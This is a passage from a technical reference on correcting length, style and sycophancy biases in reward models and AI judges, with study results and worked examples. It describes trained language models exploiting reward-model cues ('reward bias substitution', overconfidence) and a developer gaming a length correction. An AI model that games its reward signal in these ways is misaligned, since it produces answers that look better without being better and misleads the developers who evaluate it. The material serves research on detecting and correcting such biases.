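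If an ordinary comparison takes three minutes and the full procedure takes twelve, using the full procedure on every pair would quadruple the rating time, but using it on a random 10% of pairs would add only 30%. The developer could also have other raters judge the same pairs the ordinary way, then measure how often the quick and careful verdicts differ and whether the quick ones favor longer or more confident answers.

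## Can the influence of cues be removed after the ratings are collected?

Developers can reduce a cue's influence on judgments they have already collected, but they often lose some information about actual quality too. They can adjust rankings or scores for style, retrain a reward model on pairs in which the version with the cue loses, or remove the cue from the model's internal representation of an answer.

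### Adjusting rankings and scores

AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, has a correction similar to Arena's style control. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) correct the win rates for answer length. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

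Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94), though this improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favor longer answers, so the closer match suggests only that the AI judge had favored length more than they did.

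A developer could exploit the correction by truncating the answers its model gets wrong, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by discouraging large weights on length.

Developers can correct a reward model's scores in a similar way. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each word or character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead estimates the typical score at each length from a batch of scored answers and subtracts that score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small additional model to learn how reward varies with length, because the relationship may not be linear.

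### When the extra words matter

Subtracting the effect of length can rank a better answer below a worse one. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A gives the dose in 60 words. Answer B is A plus a 60-word warning for people who have stomach ulcers or take blood thinners. Answer C is A plus 60 words of padding.

Across the whole dataset, scores rise by 0.010 per word. Of this, 0.004 is a reward for length itself and 0.006 reflects the useful content that longer answers tend to contain, but the developer doesn't know this split.

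| Answer | Words | Original score | Minus 0.010 per word | Minus 0.004 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| B: dose and warning | 120 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| C: dose and padding | 120 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The full correction puts A ahead of B, although B is the safer answer. B's warning had raised its score by 0.50, but the correction subtracts 0.60 for the extra words. Under this correction, extra words raise an answer's score only if they add more value than extra words usually do. The smaller correction removes the gain from padding and keeps B ahead of A.

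The full correction treats length as a confounder, something that accompanies quality without being part of it. Length would be a confounder if the most accurate model also happened to be wordy. Someone could shorten that model's answers without making them worse, so adjusting for length would make the comparison fairer. B, however, needs some of its length to be good, because the warning takes words. Subtracting everything associated with length therefore removes some of the credit for the warning.

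As with votes on Arena, a developer can't distinguish these two situations with a regression. The developer has to shorten some answers and check whether those answers get worse.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, as in this example, and a weaker one will work. Or the cue may carry so much real information that removing any of its influence does harm. A developer can find out which by trying several strengths and checking whether any gives better results than no correction.

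In a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, two methods of removing length bias lowered reward models' overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, the models' error rate more than doubled.

### Training pairs in which the cue loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove biases by adding counterfactual pairs to the Skywork data. They started with pairs in which neither response had a given cue. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the cue, for example by inserting jargon. The new pair labeled the original chosen response as better than the rewrite. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, then trained the reward models further.

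The models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favored lists or sycophancy noticeably more than the judges did, so neither cue needed a penalty.

In every added pair, the rejected answer is the one with the cue, so training teaches the reward model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the cue might prevent this.

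Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight existing pairs instead of writing new ones. They estimate how giving each pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on a benchmark, choose weights that should reduce errors where style is misleading, and retrain the model with those weights.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

A reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h, before converting it to a score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a cue. For length, they take the average h for verbose correct answers, subtract the average h for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p. They then remove some or all of each answer's component along p:

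h′ = h − α(p·h)p

p·h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. In a two-dimensional example with h = (3, 1), p = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, p·h is 2.6 and the new representation is (1.44, −1.08). Its component along p is zero, so that direction no longer affects the score.

This projection worked for length. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model, which had favored long answers. In one newer model that had penalized long math answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

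Projection also reduced the penalty for hedging. Afterward, each model favored direct answers on questions it judged correctly and hedged answers on those it got wrong.

Results were mixed when answers ended with a stated confidence level of low, medium or high. Fully removing the cue's influence raised the correlation between a model's preferred confidence level and its own correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for high confidence had apparently contained useful information.

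Projection failed for sycophancy. It couldn't make the models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing some other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user shares a direction with signals the reward model needs.

### The newest corrections

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity most closely tracks five style features and hold them at their median values, editing less than 2% of a model's neurons. SteerRM suppresses style-related features inside the model without retraining it.

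The RM-Bench benchmark presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles, so it can show whether a correction removes a bias or reverses it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Shinoda and colleagues tested the first three corrections on one reward model, and Wang and colleagues report the others for two different models, so comparisons between the two sets of results are rough.

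| Correction | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Subtracting the typical score at each length | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | −0.1 |
| Fixing neurons at their medians | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Reweighting pairs, simple target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting pairs, finer target | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
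| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

Subtracting the typical score at each length reversed the bias, leaving the model 59.6% accurate when the correct answer was more elaborate and 80.1% accurate when it was plainer. Fixing neurons avoided the trade-off here mainly because it changed very little, though it helped somewhat more on a second reward model. The simple length penalty improved overall accuracy as much as the best newer methods in the table. Reweighting with the finer target also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

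*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to each dataset. It learns a direction for every cue on a predefined list and sets a correction strength that keeps any loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. Given new responses, it measures which cues most affect their scores and corrects for those. This step does not need data on which responses people preferred. The method edits only the final weights that turn the representation into a score.

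The version that corrects several cues at once raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 points on the RM-Bench pairs where the correct answer was the plainer one. Accuracy rose by 18.0 points on Arena votes where style conflicted with the preferred answer, and by 6.9 points on a third benchmark, which covers judging biases. All three gains were larger than those from retraining. But a reward model that scored elaborate answers lower whatever their quality would also improve on the RM-Bench pairs.

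Liu and colleagues therefore provide more useful evidence by training language models with a corrected reward model. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found that these models' answers were less needlessly verbose, less sycophantic, and of comparable quality.

### When training exploits another cue

Removing the reward for one cue can lead a language model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated the training four times with each penalty.

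| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How often confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't reveal this problem. Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The model's tendency to give in when users challenged its answers didn't change significantly.

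Lamparth and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that the penalty removes hedges, which add length and already get lower scores from reward models. Also, most of the overconfidence came from a 15-point fall in accuracy rather than the 4-point rise in stated confidence. The accuracy estimate for the strongest penalty is imprecise (95% confidence interval 29% to 52%), and the experiment covered only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

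They also retested two published corrections by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers.

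The two measures can differ because some prompts, such as requests for essays, call for longer answers than others, such as trivia questions. The correlation within each prompt matters more because a reward model only has to compare answers to the same prompt.

Projection reduced that correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, and for four of the five reward models, the answers chosen after projection beat those chosen by the uncorrected model. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method and run this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

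### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can guarantee that the correction will work in training, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test set, and therefore identical test scores, but start from different language models. After training, one model improves cleanly, one improves but exploits another cue more, one exploits another cue without improving, and one gets worse through overcorrection.

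A simplified example shows why the starting model matters. Suppose a reward model gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, and a correction removes the weight on length. One language model is equally confident in its long and short answers. Another is more confident in its short answers, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. If both features follow bell curves, training raises the first model's average confidence by 1 standard deviation with or without the correction. The second model's confidence rises by 0.5 without the correction and by 1 with it, because rewarding length favors its longer, less confident answers. The fixed test set doesn't show how either model's confidence varies with length.

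The proof assumes that features follow a bell curve and that scores depend on them linearly. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal result described at the start of this reference, in which a response's reward multiplies its starting probability. It shows that test scores can mislead developers, not that they usually do. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated with the results of using them at 0.61 to 0.75.

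A second theorem shows that a developer can tell which of the four outcomes occurred by comparing a language model trained with the correction to one trained without it, measuring both true quality and a list of other superficial cues. This works if scores and cues stay within finite limits, no cue on the list duplicates the others, and each cue can vary while the rest stay the same. The comparison can't detect a shift to a cue that isn't on the list.

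Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in some setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve reported better quality after training or selection but didn't track the other cues. The other thirteen didn't measure quality after training or selection.

### Correction or better rating?

Correcting for cues afterward takes much less work than collecting better judgments. For their AlpacaEval test, Fein and colleagues found the length direction from answers to just 293 prompts, whereas the careful rating procedure described earlier could quadruple the time each comparison takes.

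But correction can't supply facts that raters missed. If raters chose the answer with the wrong South Pole date because of its five bullet points, removing the reward for bullets would take away that answer's advantage, but it wouldn't teach the reward model which date is right.

Removing a cue also generally requires someone to name it first. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit which found that the Skywork reward model they used favored invented quotations and triple spaces between words. Few developers would think to list triple spaces as a cue. The reweighting method doesn't need a named cue, but it does need a benchmark on which the bias causes errors.

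Deciding how much of a cue's influence is legitimate also requires human judgment. In the ibuprofen example, the developer could find the right correction by scoring answers A and C and dividing the gap of 0.24 by the 60 words of padding, which gives 0.004 per word. But someone who knows about medicines would first have to confirm that C's extra words add nothing, and the developer would need similar pairs on other topics because the reward for padding may vary. Careful raters could check a small sample of pairs, and the developer could then apply the correction to the rest of the data.
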